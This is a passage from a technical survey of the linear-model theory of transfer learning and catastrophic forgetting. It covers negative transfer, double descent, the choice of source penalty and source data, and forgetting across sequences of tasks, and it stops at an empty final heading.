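A direction adds little bias if either stage learns it. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers, the variance is of order

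$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{D_{\text{ft}}}{M_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{D}{N_{\text{eff}}}\right), \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{\log M}, \quad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\log N}.$$

The logarithms allow for the shrinking learning rate. $D$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$ are effective dimensions, which count the directions in which noise gets into the weights. For noise in the target data, with $\eta_T$ as the initial learning rate of fine-tuning,

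$$D = \#\Big\{i : \lambda_i \ge \tfrac{1}{\eta_T N_{\text{eff}}}\Big\} + (\eta_T N_{\text{eff}})^2 \sum_{\text{other } i} \lambda_i^2.$$

Each direction steep enough for fine-tuning to learn counts as one, and each flatter direction counts as a fraction. The other effective dimension measures the source noise that survives fine-tuning. With $\eta_S$ as the initial learning rate of pretraining,

$$D_{\text{ft}} = \sum_{\mu_i \ge 1/(\eta_S M_{\text{eff}})} r_i^2\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_i} + (\eta_S M_{\text{eff}})^2\sum_{\text{other } i} r_i^2\,\lambda_i\mu_i.$$

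The ratio $\lambda_i/\mu_i$ appears because $M$ source examples determine the weight in direction $i$ with a variance of about $\sigma^2/(M\mu_i)$, which the target loss multiplies by $\lambda_i$. Source noise therefore raises the target loss most in directions where the target inputs vary a lot and the source inputs vary little. The expression for forgetting per unit of target gain in the previous section contained the inverse ratio, $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. So fine-tuning causes the least forgetting per unit of target gain in the same directions where pretraining is least reliable for the target task.

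Wu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form. The bounds differ only by constant factors if the covariances have the same eigenvectors and the signal is not too large relative to the noise.

### How many source examples replace a target example

The bounds show when source data alone can match $N$ target examples. Let $K$ be the set of directions that training on those target examples would learn. It is enough that

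$$M_{\text{eff}} \ge N_{\text{eff}}^2\cdot\frac{4}{\alpha D}\cdot\max_{i\in K}\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_i},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how heavy the tails of the inputs are and equals 3 for Gaussian inputs. If the source inputs vary enough in every direction in $K$, the last factor is moderate and about $N^2$ source examples suffice.

For example, let $N_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$. If the largest ratio is 1, the condition requires an $M_{\text{eff}}$ of about 133,000. If the source variance along one important target direction is a hundred times smaller, the requirement rises to 13 million. This quadratic requirement is a guarantee for a whole class of problems, and it can be much larger than a particular problem needs. When $G = H$, source examples are as good as target examples, so $N$ of them would be enough.

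Fine-tuning on even a few target examples relaxes the condition. The maximum then runs only over directions of intermediate target variance, because the target examples are enough to learn the directions of highest variance. With more target examples, the source data must cover fewer directions.

Wu and colleagues construct a case in which neither dataset works well alone. The correct weights are 1 in the first two directions and 0 elsewhere, the noise variance is 1, and the goal is an excess risk below a small number $\varepsilon$. The covariances are

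$$H = \text{diag}\big(1,\ \underbrace{\sqrt\varepsilon,\dots,\sqrt\varepsilon}_{2/\sqrt\varepsilon\ \text{copies}},\ 0,\dots\big), \qquad G = \text{diag}(\varepsilon^2,\ 1,\ 0,\dots).$$

A model trained on target data alone has to learn direction 2, since leaving that weight at zero adds $\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the error, far more than $\varepsilon$. But training fits the weights in all $2/\sqrt\varepsilon$ directions with the same variance at the same speed, so each weight picks up noise. With $N$ examples, this noise adds about $(2/\sqrt\varepsilon)/N$ to the error, and bringing that below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ examples.

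A model trained only on source data learns direction 2 quickly, but the source inputs hardly vary in direction 1. Each step multiplies the error in direction 1 by about $1 - \eta\varepsilon^2$, so learning that direction takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples.

With both datasets, the model learns direction 2 during pretraining and direction 1 during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning learning rate can be very low, about $\varepsilon$, because the target loss is steep along direction 1. The weights along the many directions of variance $\sqrt\varepsilon$ then barely change, so they pick up little noise and stay close to their pretrained values. About $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ source examples and $\varepsilon^{-1}\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ target examples suffice.

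| Training data | Examples needed | At $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ | At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ | 1,000 | $10^9$ |
| Source only | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| Both | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ times logarithms | 2,600 | $2\times10^8$ |

These figures are rough because they use 1 for every unknown constant, but they show that the logarithms can cancel the saving at moderate accuracy. The theorem guarantees an advantage only once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

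To test the role of alignment, Wu and colleagues simulated problems with 200 weights. The target eigenvalues fall off like $i^{-1.5}$ and the source eigenvalues like $i^{-2}$, but the largest $k$ source eigenvalues are in reverse order. The direction with the largest target eigenvalue therefore has a source variance of only $1/k^2$, and its ratio of target to source variance, $\lambda_1/\mu_1$, is 25, 100 or 400 for $k$ = 5, 10 or 20.

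With $k = 5$, pretraining alone matched training on target data. With $k = 10$, it did much worse, but fine-tuning a model pretrained on 5,000 source examples made up the difference with few target examples. With $k = 20$, fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training from scratch. The theory explains this pattern. For 5,000 source examples, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 590, so $M_{\text{eff}}\,\mu_1$ is about 23, 6 and 1.5 in the three cases. With a learning rate near 1, pretraining therefore learns the first direction thoroughly when $k = 5$ but only barely when $k = 20$.

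These results all concern target risk under pure covariate shift, where the two tasks share the same true weights, so they don't cover forgetting caused by conflict between the tasks. Sharing weights also makes pretraining look safe, because pretraining alone would recover those weights with enough source data, and a developer who tunes the fine-tuning rate can always set it to zero and do no worse than the pretrained model.

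### When the source weights are a worse start than zero

Under model shift, pretraining can make performance on the target task worse than no pretraining would, an effect called negative transfer. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) derives exact risks for a model with $d$ weights and fewer than $d$ examples in each dataset. As in the work of Evron and colleagues, each stage ends at the weights nearest to its starting point that fit its data exactly, and pretraining starts from zero.

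Assume that the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and let $\delta = w_T - w_S$ as before. Leaving out the factor ½ in the loss here and below, as these papers do, the expected target risks are

$$R_{\text{target only}} = \Big(1-\frac Nd\Big)\|w_T\|^2 + V, \qquad R_{\text{both}} = \Big(1-\frac Nd\Big)E + V,$$

where $V = \sigma_T^2 N/(d-N-1)$ is the effect of noise in the target data, and

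$$E = \Big(1-\frac Md\Big)\|w_T\|^2 + \frac Md\|\delta\|^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2 M}{d-M-1}$$

is the expected squared distance from the pretrained weights to $w_T$. The target examples correct a share $N/d$ of the initial error, whatever that error is. Pretraining therefore helps exactly when it starts fine-tuning closer to $w_T$ than zero is, that is, when $E < \|w_T\|^2$. Rearranged, this becomes

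$$\|w_T\|^2 - \|\delta\|^2 > \sigma_S^2\,\frac{d}{d-M-1}.$$

*Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) independently derives the same condition, with the left side written as $2\langle w_S, w_T\rangle - \|w_S\|^2$. If the source data have no noise, pretraining helps exactly when the source weights are closer to the target weights than zero is. With a single weight, $w_S = 3$ helps if $w_T = 4$ and hurts if $w_T = 1$.

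Noise makes the condition stricter and can make additional source data harmful. Let $d = 1{,}000$, $N = 100$, $\|w_T\|^2 = 10$, $\|\delta\|^2 = 4$, and both noise variances equal 1.

| Source examples | Target risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 |
| 400 | 7.6 |
| 591 | 7.2 |
| 900 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 |

With 900 source examples the left side of the condition is still 6, but the right side has risen to 10.1, so pretraining now hurts. The cause is a known weakness of exact fitting. When the number of examples is close to the number of weights, only one weight setting or a narrow range of them fits the data, and those weights have to be very large in order to reproduce the noise. The error peaks near $M = d$ and falls again on the other side, a pattern that researchers call double descent. Below the peak, Kim and colleagues find the best source sample size to be

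$$M^* = d - 1 - \sqrt{\frac{d(d-1)\,\sigma_S^2}{\|w_T\|^2-\|\delta\|^2}},$$

which gives the 591 in the table. The last row lies outside their setting and follows from the ordinary least-squares formula, in which $E = \|\delta\|^2 + \sigma_S^2 d/(M-d-1)$.

If the source covariance is the target covariance multiplied by a constant above 1, the bias stays the same and the noise from the source data is divided by that constant. Kim and colleagues call this kind of covariate shift a "free lunch". In the example with 400 source examples, multiplying the source variance by 4 lowers the source-noise term in the target risk from 0.60 to 0.15.

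#### The role of the target sample size

The condition for positive transfer does not depend on the number of target examples, $N$, so Hedges concludes that if pretraining helps with 10 target examples, it also helps with 10,000. The size of the advantage is proportional to $1 - N/d$, however, so it shrinks as $N$ grows.

The claim also depends on target inputs that vary equally in all directions. Suppose the target variances are 1 and 0.1, the target weights are (4, 1) and the source weights are (4, 3). Before any fine-tuning, the risk is 0.4 with the source weights and 16.1 with zero weights. Once there are enough target examples to learn the first weight but not the second, the risk is still 0.4 when starting from the source weights, but only 0.1 when starting from zero. Pretraining helps a lot at first and then hurts slightly, because the only weight it got right is the one that can be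 learned from the target data anyway.

In the same set-up, the advantage of pretraining over training from zero differs from the target gain of fine-tuning. This example uses noiseless source and target data, pretraining run to $w_S$, and the values of $d$, $N$, $w_T$ and $\delta$ from the table. On average, fine-tuning lowers the target risk by $(N/d)\|\delta\|^2 = 0.4$ and raises the source risk by the same amount. The advantage of pretraining is $(1-N/d)(\|w_T\|^2 - \|\delta\|^2) = 5.4$. So when target data are scarce, most of the benefit can come from the starting point, even though fine-tuning causes all of the forgetting.

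#### With a tuned penalty

Exact fitting is a weak baseline when the data are noisy, so a fair test lets training on the target data alone use its best regularization. Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, make this comparison. The usual remedy, ridge regression, adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights and so pulls them towards zero. They pull the weights towards the source estimate $\hat w_S$ instead:

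$$\min_w\ \|y - Xw\|^2 + \kappa\,\|w - \hat w_S\|^2.$$

If $C$ is the expected squared error of the source estimate as a guess at each target weight, minimizing their risk formula gives the best penalty $\kappa = \sigma_T^2/C$. The excess risk is then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\sigma_T^2}{s_k + \sigma_T^2/C},$$

where $s_k$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. Ordinary ridge has the same formula, with $C$ replaced by the average squared size of a target weight. Since the sum grows with $C$, the transfer method wins exactly when the source estimate is a better guess than zero, as with exact fitting. In the example with 1,000 weights, zero has a total squared error of 10. The source estimate has 8.3 with 400 source examples and 13.7 with 900, so tuning the target penalty limits the damage from a bad source but does not change which sources help.

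Dar and colleagues draw the target weights from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, so tuned ridge is the best possible estimator that uses only target data. Pretraining can do better because it adds information missing from the target data. But their method assumes that the developer knows how the two tasks are related. When that relation is more complicated than a rotation plus noise, they find that pulling the weights towards the source solution can do worse than ordinary ridge and be far from the best way to use the source.

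### Freezing part of the model

Developers often keep some pretrained weights fixed and train only the rest. Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, model this by dividing the target weights into $p$ free ones, a group copied from the source model and frozen, and a group set to zero. With fewer free weights than target examples, the expected squared error on new data is

$$\frac{N-1}{N-p-1}\Big(\sigma_T^2 + \|w_{\text{zeroed}}\|^2 + \mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}\Big),$$

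where $w_{\text{zeroed}}$ holds the correct values of the weights set to zero and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}$ is the expected squared error of the copied weights. The free weights treat errors in the fixed ones as additional noise, and the factor in front amplifies them. With 50 target examples, this factor is 1.7 for 20 free weights and 12 for 45.

The error peaks when the number of free target weights is close to $N$. Pretraining causes a second peak when the source model has about as many free weights as source examples, because the copied weights are then very noisy.

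Copying a weight from the source task is better than setting it to zero if the squared bias plus the variance of the source estimate is less than the square of the target weight. Suppose the source estimate averages 3 with variance 1. Copying it helps when the target weight is 2, since $1 + 1 < 4$, and hurts when the target weight is 1, since $4 + 1 > 1$. The benefit therefore depends on which weights the developer copies, even when the two tasks are related overall.

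Dar and Baraniuk also prove that the best source task is not always the one most similar to the target. An overparameterized source model underestimates the source task's true weights. With 400 examples and 800 weights, the smallest weights that fit the data exactly are, on average, half the true ones. The source task would then need a weight of 4 to transfer a weight of 2 without bias, but the larger weight also makes the estimate more variable.

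### Training the source model for transfer

A ridge penalty in pretraining removes the peak near $M = d$, since the weights no longer have to reproduce the noise exactly. It also raises the question of how large the penalty should be. Hedges shows that the best penalty for the source task is usually not the best for transfer. The answer depends on the alignment

$$\rho = \frac{\langle w_S, w_T\rangle}{\|w_S\|^2},$$

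which is the length of the target weights along the source direction relative to the source weights. If the source inputs vary equally in all directions, a source penalty $\tau$ makes the average estimate $x(\tau)\,w_S$, where $x$ falls as $\tau$ rises. Expanding the squares then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat w_S - w_T\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat w_S - w_S\|^2 + 2(1-\rho)\,x(\tau)\,\|w_S\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

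The first term on the right is the source risk, and the penalty that minimizes it is best for the source task. The best penalty for transfer is the same only when $\rho = 1$. It is stronger when $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, because the second term then favours a smaller estimate, and weaker when $\rho$ exceeds 1.

Suppose that pretraining without a penalty gives $w_S$ plus noise of total variance 2.5, that $\|w_S\|^2 = 10$, and that a penalty $\tau$ multiplies the whole estimate by $1/(1+\tau)$. The best multiplier is $10/12.5 = 0.8$ for the source task and $0.8\rho$ for transfer. The best $\tau$ is therefore 0.25 for the source task, and for transfer it is 0.56 when $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.04 when $\rho = 1.2$.

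In simulations with 500 weights and 250 source examples, Hedges found that the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the source-optimal penalty at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.7 times at $\rho = 1.2$, with the two equal at $\rho = 1$. He also gives an asymptotic formula for when transfer helps, but its threshold grows without limit as the source penalty goes to zero, while the exact finite-sample threshold does not. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the asymptotic formula.

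He then trained small neural networks on half of the classes in a dataset and fine-tuned them on the rest. Weight decay plays the role of the penalty in these experiments. The best value for the source task was about $10^{-5}$ on handwritten digits, $10^{-3}$ on small photographs and $10^{-5}$ on newsgroup posts. The best values for transfer were $10^{-2}$, $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-3}$. The higher values for transfer agree with the predicted direction for imperfectly aligned tasks, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism because the experiments do not measure $\rho$ and weight decay also changes which features a network learns. For the two image datasets, $10^{-2}$ was also the largest value he tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

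Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) conclude in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* that a developer can choose the best source penalty without knowing the target task, which seems to contradict the conclusion above. However, their model has covariate shift but no model shift, so $w_S = w_T$ and the alignment is 1. The two penalties in Hedges's analysis also coincide at that alignment. Their result also describes only how fast the risk falls as the datasets grow, so it ignores constant factors such as 1.6.

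They assume that the source and target eigenvalues fall off like $i^{-a}$ and $i^{-b}$, and that direction $i$ contributes about $i^{-1-2s}$ to the initial target risk. There are $N$ target examples and $N^\gamma$ source examples. Using both datasets gives a faster rate than the better of the two alone when

$$b - a > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{b-a}{1+2s} < \gamma < 1.$$

The first condition means the source inputs vary over many more directions than the target inputs. In this regime the best possible risks, up to constants, are $N^{-2s/(1+2s)}$ from target data alone, $N^{-\gamma}$ from source data alone and $N^{-(b-a-1+\gamma)/(b-a)}$ from both. With $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $s = 3.6$, this regime covers $\gamma$ from 0.51 to 1. For 10,000 target examples and 1,000 source examples ($\gamma = 0.75$), the formulas give 0.00031 from target data, 0.001 from source data and 0.00018 from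 both.

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning reaches the rate for both datasets, even though fine-tuning doesn't use the source data. Shabanzadeh and colleagues prove this when fine-tuning uses one pass of stochastic gradient descent. For ridge fine-tuning, they prove it for an approximation to the risk that closely matches their simulations. The source penalty that achieves this rate is proportional to $M^{1-a}$, where $M$ is the number of source examples, so it depends only on the source data.

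The condition $\gamma < 1$ requires fewer source examples than target examples. This limits what the result can explain about foundation models, because developers normally have far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data. In the model, if $b - a > 1$ and the source dataset is larger, source data alone achieve the best rate, and fine-tuning improves the risk by at most a constant factor. The large gains that developers see from fine-tuning must then come from something the model leaves out, such as a difference between $w_S$ and $w_T$.

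Shabanzadeh and colleagues also pretrained GPT-2 small on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python code. With a fixed amount of web text, pretraining gave a lower loss than training on code alone when there was little code, but the gap gradually closed as the amount of code grew. When the web text grew along with the code, the fine-tuned model's loss at first fell faster than with either dataset alone. This advantage weakened when the model made several passes through the code. The results match the direction the theory predicts, but the rates could not be checked because nobody measured the eigenvalues that determine them.

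### Choosing the source data

A developer with several sources needs a way to tell which ones help, since a bad source can do harm. Kim and colleagues use cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the target examples at a time and fine-tuning each pretrained model on the rest. They discard a source if its fine-tuned model has a held-out error too far above that of a model trained on target data alone. They then average the remaining models, giving more weight to those with lower error. In simulations with 25 target examples and three sources of 75 examples each, one source caused negative transfer when its covariance differed strongly from the target's. The procedure filtered it out, and the average beat every single-source model. Kim and colleagues have not proved that the procedure identifies the right sources in general.

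A single source can also contain both useful and harmful examples. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear regression in which half of the source examples have correct answers and the other half have answers off by a fixed amount $\Delta$. There are too few target examples to determine all the weights. The paper compares ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning with a method that uses the target examples only to choose source examples. This method searches all source subsets of a given size for the one whose fitted weights have the lowest loss on the target examples.

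As the source dataset grows, the risk of the selection method goes to zero, but the risk of pretraining and fine-tuning stays above a constant times $\Delta^2$, however small $\Delta$ is. This is because the wrong answers make the model rely on irrelevant inputs, and the target examples are too few to undo this. The target examples are still enough to tell a good subset from a bad one. If the errors are very large, the chance that a chosen subset of $\alpha n$ out of $n$ source examples contains even one wrong answer is at most about $e^{-n(1/2-\alpha)^2}$. With 1,000 source examples and a subset of 400, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

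Searching all subsets is impractical, so Driss and colleagues give each source example an adjustable weight and compute how a small change in it would alter the target loss after training. They applied this method to reward models, which score an assistant's answers according to human preferences. The source data were 155,577 preference judgements from a public website, and the target was a smaller set of expert judgements on science, mathematics and coding questions. The learned weights reduced the loss on new target examples to 0.557, from 0.663 with equal weights.

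They also varied how to use a fixed budget of target examples. At every budget, reserving 250 examples for learning the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. This supports the theorem's claim that target examples can be more useful as a guide to the source data than as training data. The experiment does not isolate the linear mechanism, since these models have about half a billion parameters and nobody knows which of the source judgements are wrong.

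## Which source and target tasks conflict most

When there are few target examples, fine-tuning changes the weights only in the directions those examples cover. The harm to the source task depends on how much that task relies on those directions and how far apart the two tasks' optimal weights are along them.

### What fine-tuning can reach

Suppose the model has more weights than target examples, and gradient descent runs until it fits those examples exactly. With the target inputs as the rows of $X$ and the answers in $y$, the gradient of the target loss is proportional to $X^\top(Xw - y)$. This is always a weighted sum of the target inputs, so the weights can move only within the span of those inputs. Training ends when $Xw = y$, which means that the weights agree with $w_T$ on every target input. These two facts determine the final weights:

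$$w_\infty = w_S + P(w_T - w_S), \qquad P = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X.$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the span of the target inputs, which the formula assumes are linearly independent. The result is the limit of the step-by-step course described earlier. The gap closes fully in directions where the target inputs vary and doesn't change in other directions.

For example, if none of the target houses has a garden, fine-tuning doesn't change the pretrained weight on gardens. If floor area and number of rooms in these houses always deviate from their averages by the same amount, fine-tuning can change the sum of their two weights but not the difference.

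As in the previous section, the formulas here leave out the factor ½ in the loss. With $\delta = w_T - w_S$ and a pretrained model at its source optimum,

$$\text{forgetting} = (P\delta)^\top G\,(P\delta).$$

The source and target tasks can have very different best weights without causing any forgetting if the difference between those weights lies outside the span of the target inputs or in a direction where the source inputs don't vary.

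### Two examples at an angle

The smallest case has one example per task. Let the source input $a$ and the target input $b$ both have length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Before fine-tuning, the model misses the target answer by $e = y_T - b^\top w_S$. Fine-tuning corrects this by adding $e\,b$ to the weights, which changes the prediction on the source input by $e\,a^\top b = e\cos\theta$. So

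$$\text{forgetting} = e^2\cos^2\theta.$$

How forgetting depends on the angle is then a question of what happens to $e$. Suppose that some moderate weights $w^*$ solve both tasks and that pretraining started from zero. Pretraining then learns only the part of $w^*$ that lies along $a$. Let $u$ be the direction perpendicular to $a$ in the plane of the two inputs, so that $b = a\cos\theta + u\sin\theta$. The pretrained model already gets the part of the target answer that comes from $a$ right, and the remaining error is $e = \sin\theta\,(u^\top w^*)$. This gives

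$$\text{forgetting} = \cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta\,(u^\top w^*)^2.$$

Forgetting is greatest at 45°, where the target example requires a substantial correction and much of that correction also changes the source prediction. At 0° the model learns nothing new from the target example, and at 90° it learns a lot without changing the source prediction.

If the labels conflict, the error $e$ doesn't shrink as the inputs become more alike. For example, a model might be trained to refuse a request in the source data and to answer a nearly identical one in the target data. For a fixed $e$, forgetting is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, so it is greatest when the overlap is greatest.

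| Angle between inputs | Shared solution, $u^\top w^* = 1$ | Fixed target error, $e = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ most for similar inputs. When the inputs are 10° apart, forgetting is 0.0002 if both answers are 1, but 3.8 if the source answer is 1 and the target answer is −1.

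At any angle above zero, some weights solve both tasks, whatever the labels. But if the labels conflict, those weights have to be very large. In the example with answers of 1 and −1, the smallest weights that fit both tasks have a length of 11.5. A theorem about tasks with a shared solution therefore excludes severe label conflict only if it also limits the size of that solution.

### Why papers disagree about similar tasks

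Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how task similarity affects forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace one such disagreement to a 2021 paper by Doan and colleagues, who inferred from an upper bound that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. That bound multiplies the largest overlap between the tasks by the size of the correction the target task still requires. It does not account for the fact that, when the tasks share a solution, the correction becomes small in exactly the directions where the overlap is large.

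Evron and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target data contain the source example and one new example at a right angle to it. Fine-tuning causes no forgetting because the source example is part of the target task, but the bound is well above zero. They prove that two tasks with a shared solution cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle between them is 0° or 90°. Principal angles extend the angle between two vectors to the spans of the two tasks' inputs. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one span and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already chosen.

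The bound is a poor guide when the tasks share a solution of moderate size, but its dependence on overlap is correct when labels conflict. Task similarity can increase or reduce forgetting. Similar inputs mean a large overlap, which increases forgetting for a given disagreement, while similar rules mean a small $\delta$, which reduces it.

Some papers measure task similarity by the angles between the inputs, and others by the distance between the true weights. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that distance between true weights does not describe standard benchmarks, where the inputs change from task to task. So a claim that similar tasks interfere more, or less, is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of similarity varies and what stays fixed.

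### Many tasks in sequence

Evron and colleagues study sequences of any length. As described earlier, they measure forgetting by the average loss over the tasks seen so far, which after $k$ rounds of training is

$$F(k) = \frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|X_t w_k - y_t\|^2.$$

They limit the scale of the inputs and assume that a single weight vector of length at most 1 solves every task, so $F$ cannot exceed 1. They call forgetting catastrophic if its worst case over all such collections of tasks does not approach zero as $k$ grows. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of severe forgetting because it covers only tasks that one model could solve together.

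If each task appears once, in an order chosen to do the most harm, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1. Evron and colleagues build such a sequence from many nearly identical tasks followed by a series that turns gradually through a right angle. Each round of training moves the weights only slightly, so they never get much closer to the shared solution. But by the end, the remaining error points in a direction that the early tasks are fully sensitive to. The construction uses 7,201 tasks to push forgetting above 0.9.

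Repeating tasks prevents this. In the bounds below, $T$ is the number of distinct tasks, $d$ is the number of weights, and $r$ is the rank of each task, meaning its number of independent examples. For simplicity, all tasks have the same rank.

| Order of tasks | Worst-case forgetting |
|---|---|
| Each task once, worst order | Approaches 1 |
| Fixed cycle, at least 3 tasks | At least $\frac{T^2}{24ek}$, at most the smaller of $\frac{T^2}{\sqrt k}$ and $\frac{T^2(d-r)}{2k}$ |
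| Random, with repeats | At most $\frac{9(d-r)}{k}$ |

The bounds for cyclic orders apply after more than $T$ full cycles. Kong and colleagues later tightened them, as Goldfarb and colleagues note. For random orders, *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) reduces the bound to the order of the smallest of $k^{-1/4}$, $\sqrt{d-r}/k$ and $\sqrt{Tr}/k$. The first term does not depend on the size of the model or the number of tasks.

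They also prove that a random order alone limits forgetting to at most order $T^{-1/4}$, even if no task repeats. Their proofs treat training on a whole task as a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) uses the same connection to derive further guarantees for random orders.

#### What applies to two stages

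None of these rates tells a developer much about pretraining followed by one round of fine-tuning. They describe what happens as $k$ grows, and here $k$ is 2. The useful result is the exact bound for two tasks trained in alternation,

$$F(k) \le \tfrac12\max_i\,(\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the principal angles and $k$ is even. With $k = 2$ this is the two-vector formula again, and the ½ comes from averaging over two tasks, one of which has zero loss. The source loss is therefore at most 0.25, on a scale where the highest possible loss is 1. So a single round of fine-tuning to an exact fit cannot erase nearly everything if a shared solution of moderate size exists.

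The most harmful angle shrinks with more alternations, from 45° to about 18° after ten rounds, while the bound on $F$ falls from 0.125 to 0.019. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but repeated training removes it slowly.

Developers often fine-tune a model several times in succession, so short sequences matter too. In a version of the worst-case construction where each task is rotated $90°/T$ from the previous one, the loss on the first task after training on the last is $\cos^{2T}(90°/T)$. This is 0.25 for two tasks, 0.42 for three, 0.61 for five and 0.78 for ten. A series of small shifts can therefore cause more forgetting than any single shift, even though the same weights could solve every task. Real fine-tuning tasks need not be arranged this unfavourably.

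### Extra weights and random rotations

In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a model with many more weights than examples might learn unrelated tasks without interference. Goldfarb and Hand (2023) prove a version of this in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*.

In their model the answers depend on a small number $\ell$ of hidden features. The learner sees $d$ noisy mixtures of them and has one weight for each. The second task has the same answers, but its inputs have gone through a random rotation in all $d$ dimensions. With $N$ examples per task, at least $\ell$ examples and at least 17 weights per example, the rise in expected loss on the first task is, with high probability, at most

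$$\Big(66\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{d}} + \tfrac{12}{d\gamma}\Big)R_0,$$

where $R_0$ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero and $\gamma$ is the strength of the signal in the inputs. More weights thus mean less forgetting. The constants are large, though: the bound falls below $R_0$ only with more than 4,356 weights per example. In simulations with 20 hidden features and 100 examples, forgetting already declined steadily as the number of weights rose to 2,000.

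Low forgetting means little if the model never learned the first task. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) shows that the loss on the first task is low both before and after training on the second if there are many more examples than hidden features and many more weights than examples. As the number of weights grows, forgetting goes to zero as a share of what the model first learned, but the limited number of examples keeps the loss itself above zero.

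#### Partial rotations

Goldfarb, Evron, Soudry and colleagues vary how related the two tasks are by rotating the inputs only within a random subspace that contains a fraction $\alpha$ of all dimensions. At $\alpha = 0$ the tasks are identical, and at $\alpha = 1$ the second is a full random rotation of the first, which makes them as unrelated as possible. Goldfarb and colleagues derive the expected forgetting for the worst-case source data of a given rank $r$. With the data and weights scaled to size 1, their formula gives the following values, up to an error of order $1/d$.

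| Weights per independent example ($d/r$) | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

Increasing the number of weights per example from 1 to 10 greatly reduces forgetting in every column. Increasing it from 10 to 100 helps substantially only when the tasks are unrelated. At $\alpha = 0.5$, forgetting approaches 0.0625 as weights are added, so overparameterization alone does not always prevent it.

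The two extremes follow from the formulas above. With one weight per independent example, the target inputs span the whole space and $P$ is the identity. Fine-tuning then replaces the source solution entirely, and the expected squared distance between the two solutions is $2\alpha$. In very large models, the rotated part of each input is almost perpendicular to everything in the source data, so an input and its rotated copy have a cosine of $1-\alpha$. Since both have the same answer, the target error is $\alpha$ times that answer, and $e^2\cos^2\theta$ becomes

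$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2.$$

This peaks at $\alpha = 0.5$, an angle of 60°. The peak moves from 45° because the answers, rather than the shared solution, now stay fixed as the angle changes.

Goldfarb and colleagues use this geometry to explain why the most dissimilar tasks sometimes interfere the most and sometimes barely interfere. In two dimensions, a fully random rotation typically leaves an angle near 45°, where interference is high. In thousands of dimensions, it leaves an angle near 90°, where interference is low.

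#### Experiments on images

The standard test of such results uses small images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently at random for each task. Goldfarb and Hand (2023) trained networks with two hidden layers on ten such tasks and varied the width of each layer from 400 to 3,600 units. Widening the network recovered a significant part of the accuracy that two methods designed to reduce forgetting recover. Mirzadeh and colleagues had earlier seen the same benefit on rotated digits.

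Goldfarb and colleagues varied task similarity by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each 28-by-28 image and changing the size of the square. In networks of width 400, forgetting was highest when the square's sides were 16 to 24 pixels long, or 33% to 73% of the image area. This range includes the predicted peak at one half, although the blank borders of digit images make the comparison rough. In networks of width 20 for digits and 40 for letters, the peak was less pronounced, and fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

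These tests suit the theory, however, because shuffling pixels is close to applying the random rotations it assumes. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge criticism that such tasks are easier than real sequences of tasks. They also caution that the number of weights in a linear model is not equivalent to the width of a network, because in their model the number of weights directly determines how much the two tasks overlap.

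### Why larger language models often forget less

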